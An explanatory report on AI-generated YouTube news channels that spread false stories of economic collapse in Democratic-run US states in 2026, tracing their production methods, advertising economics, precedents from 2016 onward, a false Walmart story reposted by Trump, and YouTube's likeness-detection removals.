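# AI-generated news channels and false stories of blue-state collapse on YouTube in 2026

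## What the channels were and how an automated news video is made

During 2026, some YouTube channels published false news reports of economic collapse in blue states, which are states that usually vote for Democrats or have Democratic governments. Their makers used generative AI for scripts, narration and pictures. Max Tani, media editor of the US news outlet Semafor, described the channels on 2 August in *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (2026). The channels reported that big companies were abandoning California, grocery stores were running out of food and teachers were quitting en masse. Many of the channels had few viewers, but some drew tens or hundreds of thousands of views. Tani gave YouTube the names of several, including New York Reports and Tax Exodus, and YouTube removed them for breaking its spam policy.

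The video titles repeatedly name the same few Democrats: California governor Gavin Newsom, New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani, New York governor Kathy Hochul, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker. Newsom came up especially often, probably because videos about him attract clicks. He is likely to run for president in 2028, so people far from California know his name and have feelings about him. His own staff searched for these videos and supplied Semafor with the figures, which may also explain some of the apparent focus on him.

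Journalists call this AI slop, meaning low-quality content made in bulk with generative AI, usually to collect views and advertising money. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes a meeting at Columbia University where researchers, journalists and people from technology companies could not agree on a definition, partly because some of them thought the term condemns satire and harmless fun along with the junk. The paper also describes a study in which professional editors judged whether texts were slop. Their judgments were subjective but tracked how useful, accurate and well written the texts were, and automated tools could not reproduce them.

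A faceless channel publishes videos with narration over stock images or clips and no presenter on screen. Many faceless channels are honest, and the format does not require AI.

### From trending topic to upload

A faceless news video starts with a subject that people are already clicking on, and making one takes little more than chatbots and a video editor. For *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed a man in Pakistan who ran anti-Muslim Facebook pages for British audiences. He sent its reporters one of the YouTube tutorials that had taught him. In the tutorial, a creator asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, for trending news and gets a summary of the latest on the US-Iran war. He pastes it into CapCut, a video editor that can generate a video from text. Then he has ChatGPT make the thumbnail, the small still picture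 that viewers see before they click.

Channel owners also seem to find their subjects by trial and error. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined 26 channels that published AI-made war news in English and Russian. Several of them concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, switched to Ukraine together, and later took up Iran. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, took this as a sign that someone was testing which conflicts drew the most viewers. Stories about California's decline could have been chosen the same way.

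A language model then writes the script. On at least one of the war channels, the video descriptions still contained the chatbot's framing text, including its suggestions for further edits, so probably no one had read them before publishing. The source material can be true. For a New York Reports video in which Wells Fargo leaves California for Florida, the makers combined a local story about a branch closing in Iowa with a Bloomberg article about a new office in South Florida. DFRLab also found accurate summaries of diplomatic news alongside reports of attacks that never happened, all in the same neutral tone.

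Once the script is written, the creator adds a voiceover. Weedon and colleagues note that many tutorials teach people to combine several tools, such as Claude for background research, ElevenLabs for the voiceover and Kling for generated video. Some channels add an avatar, a synthetic presenter who appears to speak the words. Five of the 26 war channels had AI newsreaders at digital news desks. New York Reports began with an avatar and later switched to what sounded like a real narrator. Another network, which Semafor described in September, hired actors.

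For the Wells Fargo story, the makers used stock images, clips from local news and footage of customers walking into a bank. The claim is in the narration, so the footage only has to look roughly relevant.

Much more care goes into the title. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) found that titles across the network with the actors follow a fixed pattern: a Democratic politician's name, a verb in capitals, then bad economic news, a scandal or alleged corruption. The titles often don't match the videos. In one title, Mamdani panics because Hilton is closing hotels, but the video doesn't claim that he panicked and, according to Tani, makes the opposite case. In another, Hochul refuses to approve a tax on second homes, although she had backed it.

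Finally, the owner uploads the video and starts again. *404 Media*, a technology news site, calls this "brute force attacking the algorithms", a phrase that *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) repeats. A brute force attack on a password tries every possible combination. Views of individual videos in DFRLab's network ranged from single digits to millions, but each video cost so little to make that the failures hardly mattered. The owners also reused videos, posting near-identical versions on different channels, in some cases with the first channel's branding still on them.

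### What AI made cheaper

Much of this already took little money or effort. According to *After One-Click Video* (2026), content farms were choosing topics by advertising price and writing from templates more than ten years ago. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime and online moneymaking, points out that many passive-income schemes earn so little per item that they needed automation to turn a profit well before language models were widely available. Putting a verb in capitals requires no software, copying a clip from local television takes a minute, and uploading to YouTube is free.

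AI made writing, narration, artwork and presenters cheaper. It also let people make videos without being fluent in the audience's language. The man in Pakistan told the Bureau that his English was poor and that he had not looked at what his videos said, though the Bureau doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reproduces a real person's request to a chatbot that shows how little skill and money people need to start making automated videos, or at least how little they think they need. The writer was a complete beginner with no money to invest, did not want to appear on camera, and knew only how to import and export files in CapCut. They wanted free AI tools to make entire videos on a subject in high demand, and they hoped to be earning within two months. They also asked for a topic that was helpful and within YouTube's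 guidelines, so interest in this business model is not a sign of bad intent.

AI-generated videos still take some work to make. In 2025 a student in the Philippines who made AI cartoons about a kitten needed one or two hours for each clip, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025). *After One-Click Video* reports that by autumn 2026 its first author was making three to five videos a day by having a language model write a program that draws every frame, and was personally checking each video. These tools do not remove the work of checking, so a channel that skips it saves much of the labour that remains. Skipped checks probably explain many of the errors in the blue-state videos, but not the titles that contradict their own videos, which look more deliberate.

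### How YouTube distributes and pays

YouTube recommends videos on its home page and next to whatever a person is already watching. It chooses them based mainly on what that person has watched, searched for, subscribed to and liked, and on the habits of similar viewers. It also measures each video's appeal (whether people click on it or ignore it), engagement (whether they keep watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). YouTube tells creators that it uses fresh performance data for every video instead of relying on past results, which gives an unknown channel a chance with each upload. It also advises them to use a consistent style of title and thumbnail.

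None of the three measurements assesses accuracy. YouTube's *Recommendations* states that the company also considers a channel's reputation and quality, uses outside evaluators, and gives high-quality sources more prominence on subjects such as news. YouTube also reduces recommendations of borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. If YouTube's description is right, Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body with an interest in the matter, goes too far in arguing that accuracy and sourcing do not directly enter ranking at all. YouTube's measures evidently did not stop New York Reports from reaching almost 300,000 views with the Wells Fargo story.

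In principle, a misleading title should count against a video in the satisfaction measurement, because viewers who feel cheated will leave or complain. But viewers who believe the story have no reason to feel cheated. Someone who already thinks California is falling apart may well enjoy the video and watch to the end, which would give YouTube grounds to recommend another.

Channels earn money through the YouTube Partner Program, which gives them a share of advertising revenue. To qualify for this share, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers plus either 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year or 10 million views of Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, in the past 90 days. YouTube reviews each channel when it joins and keeps checking it afterwards. It pays the channel 55% of net advertising revenue on ordinary videos and 45% of the revenue it allocates to the channel for Shorts.

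YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives the example of a video with 5,000 views. One ad runs on 1,000 of those views and two ads run on another 500, for 2,000 ads in total. Advertisers pay $7, or $3.50 per thousand ads. At a 55% share, the channel would keep $3.85. Its revenue per thousand views, which counts all 5,000 views and is measured after YouTube takes its share, would be 77 cents.

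The rate depends heavily on where the viewers live. Weedon and colleagues give reported advertising rates of about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, which gives people in poorer countries a reason to make videos about American governors. If a video had 300,000 American views with one ad on each, advertisers would pay $1,500 to $2,100, and the channel would keep roughly $825 to $1,155. Views without ads would lower that amount, and several ads per view would raise it. Tani's August report doesn't include earnings for the blue-state channels. DFRLab saw ads running on the war videos but could not tell whether the channels belonged to the Partner Program. For comparison, the kitten cartoonist made $9,000 in his best month.

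This arithmetic is the same whether or not the story is true. False stories are also easier to supply, because big retailers rarely leave a state, but a channel that invents departures can announce a new one every day.

YouTube bars repetitive or mass-produced videos, which it calls "inauthentic content", from earning ad money. A channel can therefore earn as much from a false title as from a true one only while it passes review. Starting over will also become harder from 1 February 2027, when YouTube will require new applicants to its ad revenue program to have 8,000 hours of viewing or 20 million Shorts views. Channels already in the program are exempt.

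### Deepfakes, false stories, spam and influence operations

Coverage of the channels mixes several different problems. Tani's August report, for instance, covers accounts that Newsom's office got removed through a YouTube tool for finding people's faces, as well as channels that YouTube removed as spam. The New York Reports videos that Tani describes relied largely on stock images and news clips, but a reader could easily conclude that all the accounts and channels carried fake footage of Newsom.

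A deepfake is synthetic video, image or audio that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. For example, Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* describes two YouTube channels that showed a synthetic Jack Smith, the former special counsel, at a desk reading scripts about legal trouble for Donald Trump and his allies. The channels drew more than a million views. An invented newsreader is also synthetic, but it is not a deepfake because it doesn't impersonate anyone.

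People can also tell a false story over real footage, as with the Iowa bank branch. Some videos mix the two methods. Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* found invented British government policies in videos that used clips from Keir Starmer's old press conferences. The audio did not match his lips, and the fact-checkers strongly suspected it was AI-made. Weedon and colleagues report the researcher Renée DiResta's argument that a synthetic image and a real photograph out of context can serve the same purpose in a campaign. If she is right, a notice that a video contains AI does little to help viewers judge whether to believe it.

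In August, YouTube acted on the part of its *Spam Policy* about using automation or AI to produce repetitive content with minimal changes. The policy also covers other behaviour, such as posting identical comments under hundreds of videos. Because the rule on repetitive content concerns behaviour rather than accuracy, it can apply to true stories and doesn't necessarily cover a single elaborate lie.

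An influence operation is a coordinated, concealed effort by a state or political actor to sway opinion. The Conversation's *An AI-driven influence operation is spreading pro-China propaganda across YouTube* describes one called Shadow Play, with at least 30 channels and about 120 million views. Its operators used generative AI and an avatar, much as the commercial channels do. The Smith videos were both deepfakes and slop, and the same videos would also have been part of an influence operation if a government had secretly commissioned them.

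DiResta suggests that "slop" is probably the wrong word if learning who is behind the content would change how dangerous it seems. People close to Newsom suspected a foreign power, but the network that Tani traced in September appeared to be after advertising money. Google's *Deceptive practices*, a set of rules for publishers that carry its ads, has no exception for that motive. It forbids aiming political content at another country while hiding one's own, so a publisher abroad with no interest in politics could break it by posing as a New Yorker.

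## Automated partisan video on YouTube from 2016 to spring 2026

People were making money from invented American political news before anyone did it with AI video. During the 2016 presidential campaign, residents of Veles, a small town in Macedonia, ran at least 100 websites about US politics, most of them supporting Donald Trump. Their biggest success was a supposed quotation from Hillary Clinton saying that Trump should run for president, which drew more than 480,000 shares, reactions and comments on Facebook. According to The World's *Kids in Macedonia made up and circulated many false news stories* (2016), a story that popular could earn a few thousand dollars a day, though the young people running the sites typically earned a few thousand a month.

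Most of them copied their articles. One teenager showed an Associated Press reporter how he took stories from The Political Insider, a right-wing American site, and got more than 685,000 page views a week.

The teenagers who became famous were imitating a lawyer, Trajche Arsov. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018) traced the first site to Arsov and his brother, who registered it in September 2015. They had tried a site about cars and found that politics did better. Arsov also tried liberal stories, but he said he could find only 10 liberal Facebook groups for every 100 conservative ones. He worked with two American publishers and hired American and British writers, because Google wanted sites that carried its ads to publish original articles. The reporters found no link between the sites and Russia. Google and Facebook moved to cut off the sites' advertising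 only after BuzzFeed News had exposed them, and Arsov's Facebook pages stayed up until April 2018.

### Robot voices and hired narrators

YouTube channels copied articles too. *Lead Stories Launches YouTube Channel With Automatically Generated Videos* (Schenk, 2018) described channels that had a robot voice read news articles over loosely related photos, a practice that went back to at least 2015. In early 2017 the researcher Jonathan Albright found 19 channels with more than 80,000 computer-generated news videos. He thought they were meant to influence search results more than to collect clicks, according to Elon University's *Media highlights Albright's expanded research on the spread of 'fake news'*.

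By 2018 the method was drawing large audiences. VICE News reported on dozens of channels that turned posts from right-wing blogs into pro-Trump videos. The operators probably used a program to collect the posts, converted the text to speech, added pictures and uploaded the result automatically. Some channels published hundreds of videos a day. The busiest, Breaking News Today, had almost 150 million views and a verification tick from YouTube. One of its videos, with 6.6 million views, was about a soldier sitting by a rural road and didn't mention Trump. Christoph Burseg, the marketing expert who spotted the network, thought such videos brought in subscribers who would then watch the political ones.

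Burseg suspected that only a couple of people ran all the channels, but no one identified them. Many of the videos had no ads. Another marketing expert concluded that Breaking News Today was sending viewers to blogs that could make money from them. Right Wing News, one of those blogs, denied involvement. Its manager blamed foreigners for stealing its articles and said that YouTube had found no violation. YouTube had taken no visible action when VICE published its story.

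In December 2019 CNN found more channels posing as American news outlets. GigaLaw's *YouTube Automatically Recommends Channels Posing as News Outlets* (2019) notes that YouTube's recommendations helped them reach millions of views. Media Matters said the channels' operators were probably in Southeast Asia.

Partisan YouTube channels were using hired narrators by 2020. DFRLab's *Inauthentic YouTube channels spam partisan content from fringe sites*, a joint investigation with the technology site CNET, covered at least 15 channels whose narrators read articles from fringe right-wing websites, often word for word. One channel had more than 102 million views. The operators stretched or squashed Trump's face in their thumbnails, probably to keep YouTube's filters from recognising duplicates. They also looked for narrators with American accents. CNET traced one narrator, hired through the freelance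 marketplace Fiverr, to Bosnia. *Inside a pro-Trump YouTube disinformation network that spans Vietnam to Bosnia* (Nieva, 2020) describes him as a 25-year-old with about 3,300 subscribers on his own channel. In another video, the narrator stumbled over "anonymity" and mispronounced the name of the US treasury secretary.

Three of the channels showed signs of a Vietnamese-speaking operator. DFRLab thought money was the likely motive, partly because one channel asked for donations, but it could not prove this or show that the channels had a common owner. YouTube had removed the channels by the time DFRLab published.

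Political operators used similar techniques. *Spamouflage Goes to America*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, describes a pro-Chinese spam network that began posting English videos against US policy in June 2020, with awkward automated voiceovers. Shadow Play, another pro-China network, started in mid-2022 and published more than 4,500 videos. Some praised the Chinese company Huawei and attacked Apple, according to The Strategist's *Shadow Play*. YouTube removed at least 19 of the network's roughly 30 channels, according to Radio Free Asia's *China uses AI to generate propaganda on YouTube, report finds*. DFRLab's *Fringe YouTube channels promote pro-Kremlin narratives in Africa* (2024) covers another 20 channels that published anti-Western videos for African audiences, possibly with AI narration.

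### Canada in 2025

Canada's Liberals won the federal election of April 2025 under Mark Carney, and close results in some districts prompted talk of recounts and fraud. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada*, from July 2025, identified 42 AI-generated channels posing as Canadian news sources. Some videos announced that the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, had won a recount and was returning to parliament. Three channels used the same script about Carney crying over a ruling, with a few words changed. One of these videos reached 220,000 views.

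Seventeen videos described missing ballots or other irregularities in Vancouver South. No federal district had that name in the 2025 election, and DFRLab found no credible report of problems in the district that replaced it. A language model may have generated the story, and the operators may not have known that they were publishing a new false claim. The channels in the 2020 case relied on false articles written by other people, which they read aloud.

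DFRLab did not identify who ran the channels. It cited the higher advertising rates for Western audiences as an incentive, but had no evidence of these owners' motives. YouTube suspended most of the channels during the investigation, after they had received more than five million views.

In July, YouTube tightened its rules on earning money from mass-produced videos. In August, human presenters began appearing on some of the Canadian channels. *‘Spam’ videos use actors to spread fake Canadian political, western separatism content*, a Canadian Press article from November 2025, identified three channels whose hosts advertised elsewhere as voiceover artists or presenters. "Reporter Andrew Wilson" was a voiceover artist in Pennsylvania with a different surname. One script referred to "Trudeau's government" five months after Justin Trudeau had resigned. It also described a news conference by Alberta's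 premier, Danielle Smith, at a time when, according to her office, she was on vacation.

The timing suggests the operators hired people to get around the new rules. They may also have noticed that viewers preferred to see a face. One commenter said that seeing the host felt "less clickbaity". Aengus Bridgman, who directs the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University, thought the main aim was to make money from clicks. Two of the three channels published both left-leaning and right-leaning videos, which fits his view. The owner of the third, Canadian Zone, called it a legitimate media business and denied using AI. YouTube confirmed in October, before the article came out, that it had terminated the channels, but one with 60,000 subscribers was back by the end of the month.

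### British politics and foreign wars

The British channels were much bigger. In December 2025 the non-profit Reset Tech counted more than 150 channels that attacked the Labour government and made false accusations against Prime Minister Keir Starmer. They had 5.3 million subscribers, more than 56,000 videos and almost 1.2 billion views that year, or roughly 21,000 views per video. They combined AI scripts with British narrators. Reset Tech identified 420 channels across Europe, including ones in German, French, Spanish and Polish.

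Reset Tech attributed the trend to cheap AI tools and quick profits. It said that Russian speakers ran some of the European channels, but this is weak evidence of government involvement because they may have been seeking advertising revenue. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO finds 420 YouTube channels allegedly spreading political misinformation across Europe* (2025) quotes the Guardian's account of the removals. YouTube's own checks had caught some of the British channels and videos, but all 150 came down only after the newspaper contacted the company, though before it published its article.

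Starmer was also a target on TikTok. *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK’s Prime Minister and Government* (Smith and Maitland, 2025) found 73 accounts that posted deepfakes, apparently for profit, of him announcing invented taxes and authoritarian measures.

The war channels that DFRLab examined in March 2026 had an even higher total, more than 1.8 billion views across 26 channels. The total includes every view since each channel began, and a single channel accounts for more than a billion of them. Some of the accounts are years old, one dating from 2007. DFRLab suspected that someone had turned them into content farms in 2025, so part of the total may come from videos they published before then.

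DFRLab could not identify the operators. Their switching between wars suggested that they were looking for viewers, but the false reports of Russian strikes, including one that supposedly destroyed a Ukrainian port, could also serve a political purpose. Twenty-three of the 26 channels were still active on the day of publication. Others had disappeared during the research, and new ones with the same features had replaced them.

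### The Alberta channels and their Dutch owners

Separatists in Alberta, an oil-rich province in western Canada, spent early 2026 collecting signatures for a referendum on leaving the country. *Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) gives its eventual date as 19 October. In April, the same research group published *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube videos about secession. They started with the titles on The Canadian Reporter, one of the channels from the Canadian Press investigation, and searched for other channels with nearly identical titles. They identified 20 channels with nearly 40 million views in total. The Canadian Reporter had passed 15 million views and 90,000 subscribers, despite its brush with termination the previous October.

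The researchers transcribed 4,474 videos, cut them into one-minute pieces and used a language model to classify each piece. In videos that mentioned Alberta, 65% of the pieces presented the province as a victim of unfair treatment, compared with 40% on real separatist channels. About 7% favoured joining the United States, compared with 0.6% on the real channels. The researchers only spot-checked the model's classifications, but the difference on annexation is too large for a few errors to explain.

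Some channels used AI voices or avatars, and five used real people. These presenters claimed to be local but repeatedly gave themselves away. One talked about the "Atlanta prosperity project" instead of the Alberta Prosperity Project, a separatist group. A narrator in Pennsylvania claimed to have spoken to people in small towns in British Columbia. In another video, the voice said "cough", apparently reading a stage direction aloud.

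Ross and colleagues could not determine who was behind the channels or why they were made. They flagged a possible covert influence operation and thought that the support for annexation made a political aim plausible. Reporters at the Canadian broadcaster CBC soon found a financial explanation. They noticed that some of the associated Twitter accounts came from the Netherlands, then found a presenter in Calgary who had kept his correspondence with the people who hired him. He had read a script about separatism as an audition and heard nothing back, but the recording ended up on YouTube. Three other presenters were Americans, including a former professional golfer in Indiana. In Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions* (2026), CBC reporter Eric Szeto said that at least three channels had Dutch connections and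 that money was the motive.

DutchNews.nl's *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) reports that one of three Dutch suspects admitted his involvement to the broadcaster BNR and the other two denied theirs. All three had links to an online course that teaches people to make money from faceless channels. The man who admitted involvement denied there was a coordinated network and said the channels copied one another. Pixel Envy's *Dutch Broadcaster Confirms Identity of Someone Running an Alberta Separatist YouTube Channel* finds the financial motive believable and estimates that The Canadian Reporter could earn between $3,960 and $63,360 a year from ads.

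A commercial motive could also explain the annexation stories, since a story about Albertans wanting to become Americans has obvious appeal to an American audience. Of the 491 commenters who mentioned where they lived, a majority said the United States. However, those 491 were less than 1% of all commenters, and people can lie about their location.

YouTube was still reviewing the channels when the April study came out, according to CP24's *Network of YouTube channels pushing U.S. annexation and Alberta secession narrative* (2026). It later shut down 30 of them.

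### Videos against Trump

Some of these channels serve audiences other than conservatives. *The Infinite Slop Machine* (Neylan, Nazari and colleagues, May 2026) describes 20 channels for Canadian and some American viewers that criticised Trump's tariffs and made the United States look weak. In the videos, Canada and China always seemed to have an effective answer. Some videos had almost a million views. The makers used InVideo, a program that generates videos from written prompts, and often left its logo on screen.

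A related group of channels focused on the Philippines and reported naval clashes with Malaysia that both navies denied. The two groups had at least 29 accounts and published more than 7,300 videos between March and December 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the owners wanted revenue or influence. They hypothesized that someone might be building an audience to use for propaganda later. Four of the accounts were inaccessible by April 2026, so most were apparently still up when the study appeared.

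The fake Jack Smith videos were also made for Trump's opponents. One title, "Kash Patel FREEZES As Judge PLAYS FBI Wiretaps", has the same structure as the titles about Mamdani and Hochul, with the FBI director in their place. Indicator placed the two Smith channels in a wider market for AI-made legal drama, where 24 channels had more than 1.7 billion views in total. Most of that market seems to have little to do with party politics, and its usual subjects are fabricated courtroom scenes and police bodycam footage. Indicator excluded a channel with over 800 million views from the total because it had only recently switched to legal videos. The same precaution would have made the war channels' total easier to interpret.

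In 2026, the research company Graphika found more than 140 channels with deepfakes of people including Rachel Maddow, a liberal television host. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) also found more than 150 accounts on YouTube and other platforms that used a recurring cast of invented AI experts. One of these experts appeared on 154 channels and became a meme. Much of the commentary was factual, but anti-Western and pro-China views recurred. Most of the YouTube videos carried an AI label, but viewers sometimes still left questions for the experts.

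Graphika found these accounts in May and June. By the time it published its findings in July, more than 200 of the YouTube channels were gone. It could not identify the operators or confirm that they worked together, but it considered money a possible motive for some of them.

### Money and politics

The best evidence about motive comes from Veles and the Netherlands, where people who ran or owned the operations told reporters they were businesses. They had reason to say this even if it wasn't true, since it is more comfortable to admit wanting money than wanting to break up Canada. But Arsov said he tried cars and liberal politics as topics first, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to elect Trump, even though he was a right-leaning libertarian who enjoyed the subject.

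In the British, Russian-language and Graphika cases, investigators had to infer the motive from the videos and the accounts. Such inferences can easily be wrong. In the Alberta case, support for annexation seemed politically motivated until someone identified the owners.

The channels also do not favour the same party everywhere. Arsov found more customers on the American right in 2016, but by 2025 attacking Trump clearly drew an audience and may have made money. Many recent channels attack whoever is in office, including Starmer, Carney and Trump. Attacks on governors and mayors in blue states fit this pattern, since conservative viewers in 2026 could not blame Democrats in Washington for much.

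### What AI changed

YouTube channels were publishing huge numbers of videos before language models wrote their scripts. Albright's 19 channels averaged more than 4,000 videos each by early 2017. The British channels averaged about 370, and the InVideo channels typically published two a day, far fewer than the busiest robot channels of 2018. Language models added a fresh script for every video. Arsov had to pay writers for original articles, and the 2020 channels had to copy theirs, which made duplicates easier to find. A model can now rewrite one story for several channels in seconds, or invent one.

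Synthetic voices were already almost free in 2018, but they sounded robotic. Better voices and avatars let a channel pass for a newsroom at little cost, and a human presenter has become one of the more expensive parts of production. The Next Web reports a rate of $26 per script in a listing connected to Virelox, the company behind the network of paid actors that Tani described in September. At the American advertising rates given earlier, with one ad per view, a video would need roughly 7,000 to 9,500 views to cover that fee. Many of the Canadian and British videos would easily have covered it.

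Setting up a channel is also quick. Five of the channels in the Philippine group were created on 23 June 2025 and published their first videos two days later.

The operators also work in more languages. The channels VICE reported on and those in the 2020 investigation made English videos for Americans from English articles. By 2026, investigators had found similar operations in German, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian, Korean and Portuguese. Even with fluent scripts, some presenters lacked local knowledge and couldn't pronounce Regina, the capital of Saskatchewan.

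None of these investigations established how many channels one person can run, though AI must have raised the number because it removes so much of the work. The 154 channels that share one face could belong to a single owner or to many customers of the same service. Matching scripts may not show common ownership either, if the Dutch operator was telling the truth and the channels were copying each other.

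## January to July 2026: the false Walmart story and the removals sought by Newsom's office

In January 2026 Donald Trump shared a video with a false story about Walmart. Its title was "California Governor PANICS as Walmart Shuts Down 250+ Stores Across State", and it came from the YouTube channel @MeganWright62, which mostly published AI-generated videos about California's supposed collapse. According to the video, Walmart was preparing to close the stores because it couldn't afford the state's minimum wage of $22 an hour.

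California's minimum wage was $16.90. Walmart had 303 stores in the state, all of them open, so closing 250 would have eliminated more than four in five. The company had just added a store in Eastvale, according to CNN Newsource's *Trump falsely claims Walmart is closing 250 California stores* (2026).

### From YouTube to the president's account

Trump posts mainly on Truth Social, a social network he created. On the evening of Wednesday 28 January, his account published at least 48 posts in 36 minutes, according to The Daily Beast's *Frantic Trump, 79, Unleashes Self-Soothing Conspiracy Posting Rampage*. They included the Walmart video and another in which a synthetic newsreader said that Newsom was under pressure to resign because his office had laundered drug money with Mexican cartels. The posts resumed at about six the next morning, at roughly one a minute for 40 minutes, according to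 The Daily Beast's *Newsom Mocks Trump, 79, Over Utterly Deranged Posting Spree*.

Trump shared the Walmart video twice, probably out of habit. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) analysed the 2,249 posts from his account in the first four months of the year and found that he regularly posted a video from X without naming the source, then immediately reposted it with a screenshot of the X post. Asianet Newsable reported that one of the Walmart posts carried text from an X account called MAGA X TIMES DAILY NEWS, which fits this pattern. If he followed the pattern here, the two posts went up moments apart on Wednesday night. CNN dates the posting spree to Wednesday night and Thursday morning but gives no separate times for the Walmart posts.

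Someone on X had therefore probably copied the video before it reached Trump. He may never have seen the YouTube channel, where dozens of similar titles would have made the video look suspicious. He also may not have published the posts himself, since the White House told NPR that staff handle some of them.

Newsom's press office replied on X the same night that all 303 stores were open. In response to the cartel video, it wrote that "Governor Newsom is not Pablo Escobar". On Thursday morning Walmart told CNN that the story was inaccurate and that it was not carrying out mass closures in California for any reason. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale published both denials that day in *Trump twice promotes phony claim that Walmart is closing 250 California stores*. The Next Web's *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (2026) incorrectly reports that Trump shared the claim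 after CNN had debunked it. CNN was responding to his posts, so he did not ignore its fact check, though he could easily have looked up the correct minimum wage.

On Wednesday night an aide to Newsom also took a screenshot of the YouTube channel, which showed many recent videos with similar false claims. By Thursday morning almost all of the anti-Newsom videos were gone. Dale does not report who deleted them. YouTube usually acts against whole accounts in these cases, but this one was still up and nearly empty, which suggests that the owner deleted the videos, perhaps hoping to save the channel.

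### How far the story travelled

The anonymous channel already had an audience. Tani calls it popular and lists it among the accounts whose videos drew tens or hundreds of thousands of views. Neither he nor Dale gives a view count for the Walmart video, so it is impossible to calculate how many views Trump added.

Trump had 11.6 million followers on Truth Social, but far fewer people would have seen the posts. NPR cites polling from around the 2024 election in which only 6% of people used Truth Social for news at least once a week, compared with 30% for X. The Walmart posts also appeared among dozens of others published within the hour. Many people probably first heard the story from Newsom's reply or from CNN's article, which local stations republished, so they saw the claim and the correction together.

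Trump's posts may have earned the channel's owner nothing. His account often uploads copies of material from X, and if it did so with this video, views on Truth Social didn't count on YouTube or earn advertising money there. Within hours, the owner's channel had lost most of its videos. A commercial operator might well prefer a few hundred thousand views that draw little notice to a president's attention.

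A false story from an anonymous channel can reach the president more easily than before. Near the end of his first term, the videos Trump posted came largely from Fox News, other right-leaning outlets or the White House. By 2026 many came from TikTok and Instagram, including some made by amateurs or AI. Fox has editors who might have called Walmart to check the story. The @MeganWright62 video apparently reached Trump after only one X user copied it and one prominent account copied it again.

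It is unclear whether the story harmed Walmart. Asianet Newsable reported that the mood among small investors on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, had gone from bullish to bearish on the company within a week. But the number of messages was normal, and nothing connects the change to the video.

### The search for more accounts

Two members of Newsom's staff told Tani that they were less alarmed by the false claims than by not knowing where the videos came from. They were used to Trump sharing dubious things. The office began monitoring AI-generated spam more closely and found AI-narrated videos with stories that Kroger was shutting a distribution centre, Costco was closing stores, Shell was closing petrol stations, and General Motors and Ford were closing plants in California. According to Tani, neither carmaker had had a factory in the state for decades.

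Few politicians have the staff to search on this scale. Newsom had 24 communications staff, twice as many as in January 2020, at a cost of at least $2.6 million a year, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Inside Gavin Newsom’s Taxpayer-Funded Team That Never Stops Posting* (2026). Brandon Richards, who spoke to Semafor about the videos, had a job devoted to rapid response. He called YouTube and other big platforms helpful partners but expected the problem to get worse unless all of them made large changes, because their algorithms were "rewarding lies".

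By the start of August, Newsom's office said that it had worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts since January, and that YouTube had removed them. Tani's report does not include confirmation from YouTube.

Tani writes that "many" of the 700 accounts had AI-generated content that Newsom's team considered false or highly misleading about him or the state. The rest could have been almost anything that used his face, including advertising scams, so 700 may overstate the number of channels about California's collapse. The Next Web puts the number with false claims at more than 100, but it gives no source, and the figure does not appear in Tani's report, on which its article draws. The true number is unknown and could be, for example, 150 or 600.

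The office attributed the removals to likeness detection (Semafor calls it "likeness protection"), YouTube's system for finding videos that use an enrolled person's face. But the office was counting from January, and YouTube opened the system to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists only on 10 March, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the early removals may have gone through YouTube's ordinary privacy complaints process. A YouTube executive told Axios, in *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025), that people could already use that process to report AI fakes of their face or voice. Newsom might also have enrolled earlier as a creator, if one of his channels belonged to the Partner Program. YouTube did not disclose who was in the pilot.

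### How likeness detection works

YouTube developed the system with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and offered it to Partner Program members in October 2025. After the March pilot, YouTube opened it to entertainers in April, whether or not they had a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May, YouTube opened it to all creators aged 18 and over, though the tool was still experimental and not available in every country.

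To enrol, a person agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology, then submits a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days. YouTube uses the video and images in the person's uploads to make a template, a mathematical description of the face that a computer can compare with others.

YouTube then checks each new video once, at upload, for faces that match an enrolled template. The process resembles Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of copyrighted material. YouTube does not check older videos for matches, so a fake posted before Newsom enrolled would not show up. His staff would have to find and report it themselves.

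Possible matches go into a list that the enrolled person can filter by a video's views or a channel's subscribers. For each one there are three options:

- ask YouTube to remove the video as a violation of privacy
- ask for its removal on copyright grounds, if it reuses the person's own footage
- archive the match, which leaves the video online

Managers and editors of the enrolled person's channel can review the list and file the requests. YouTube does not normally accept privacy complaints from a person's employees or colleagues, so without the tool Newsom or his legal representative would have had to file each complaint.

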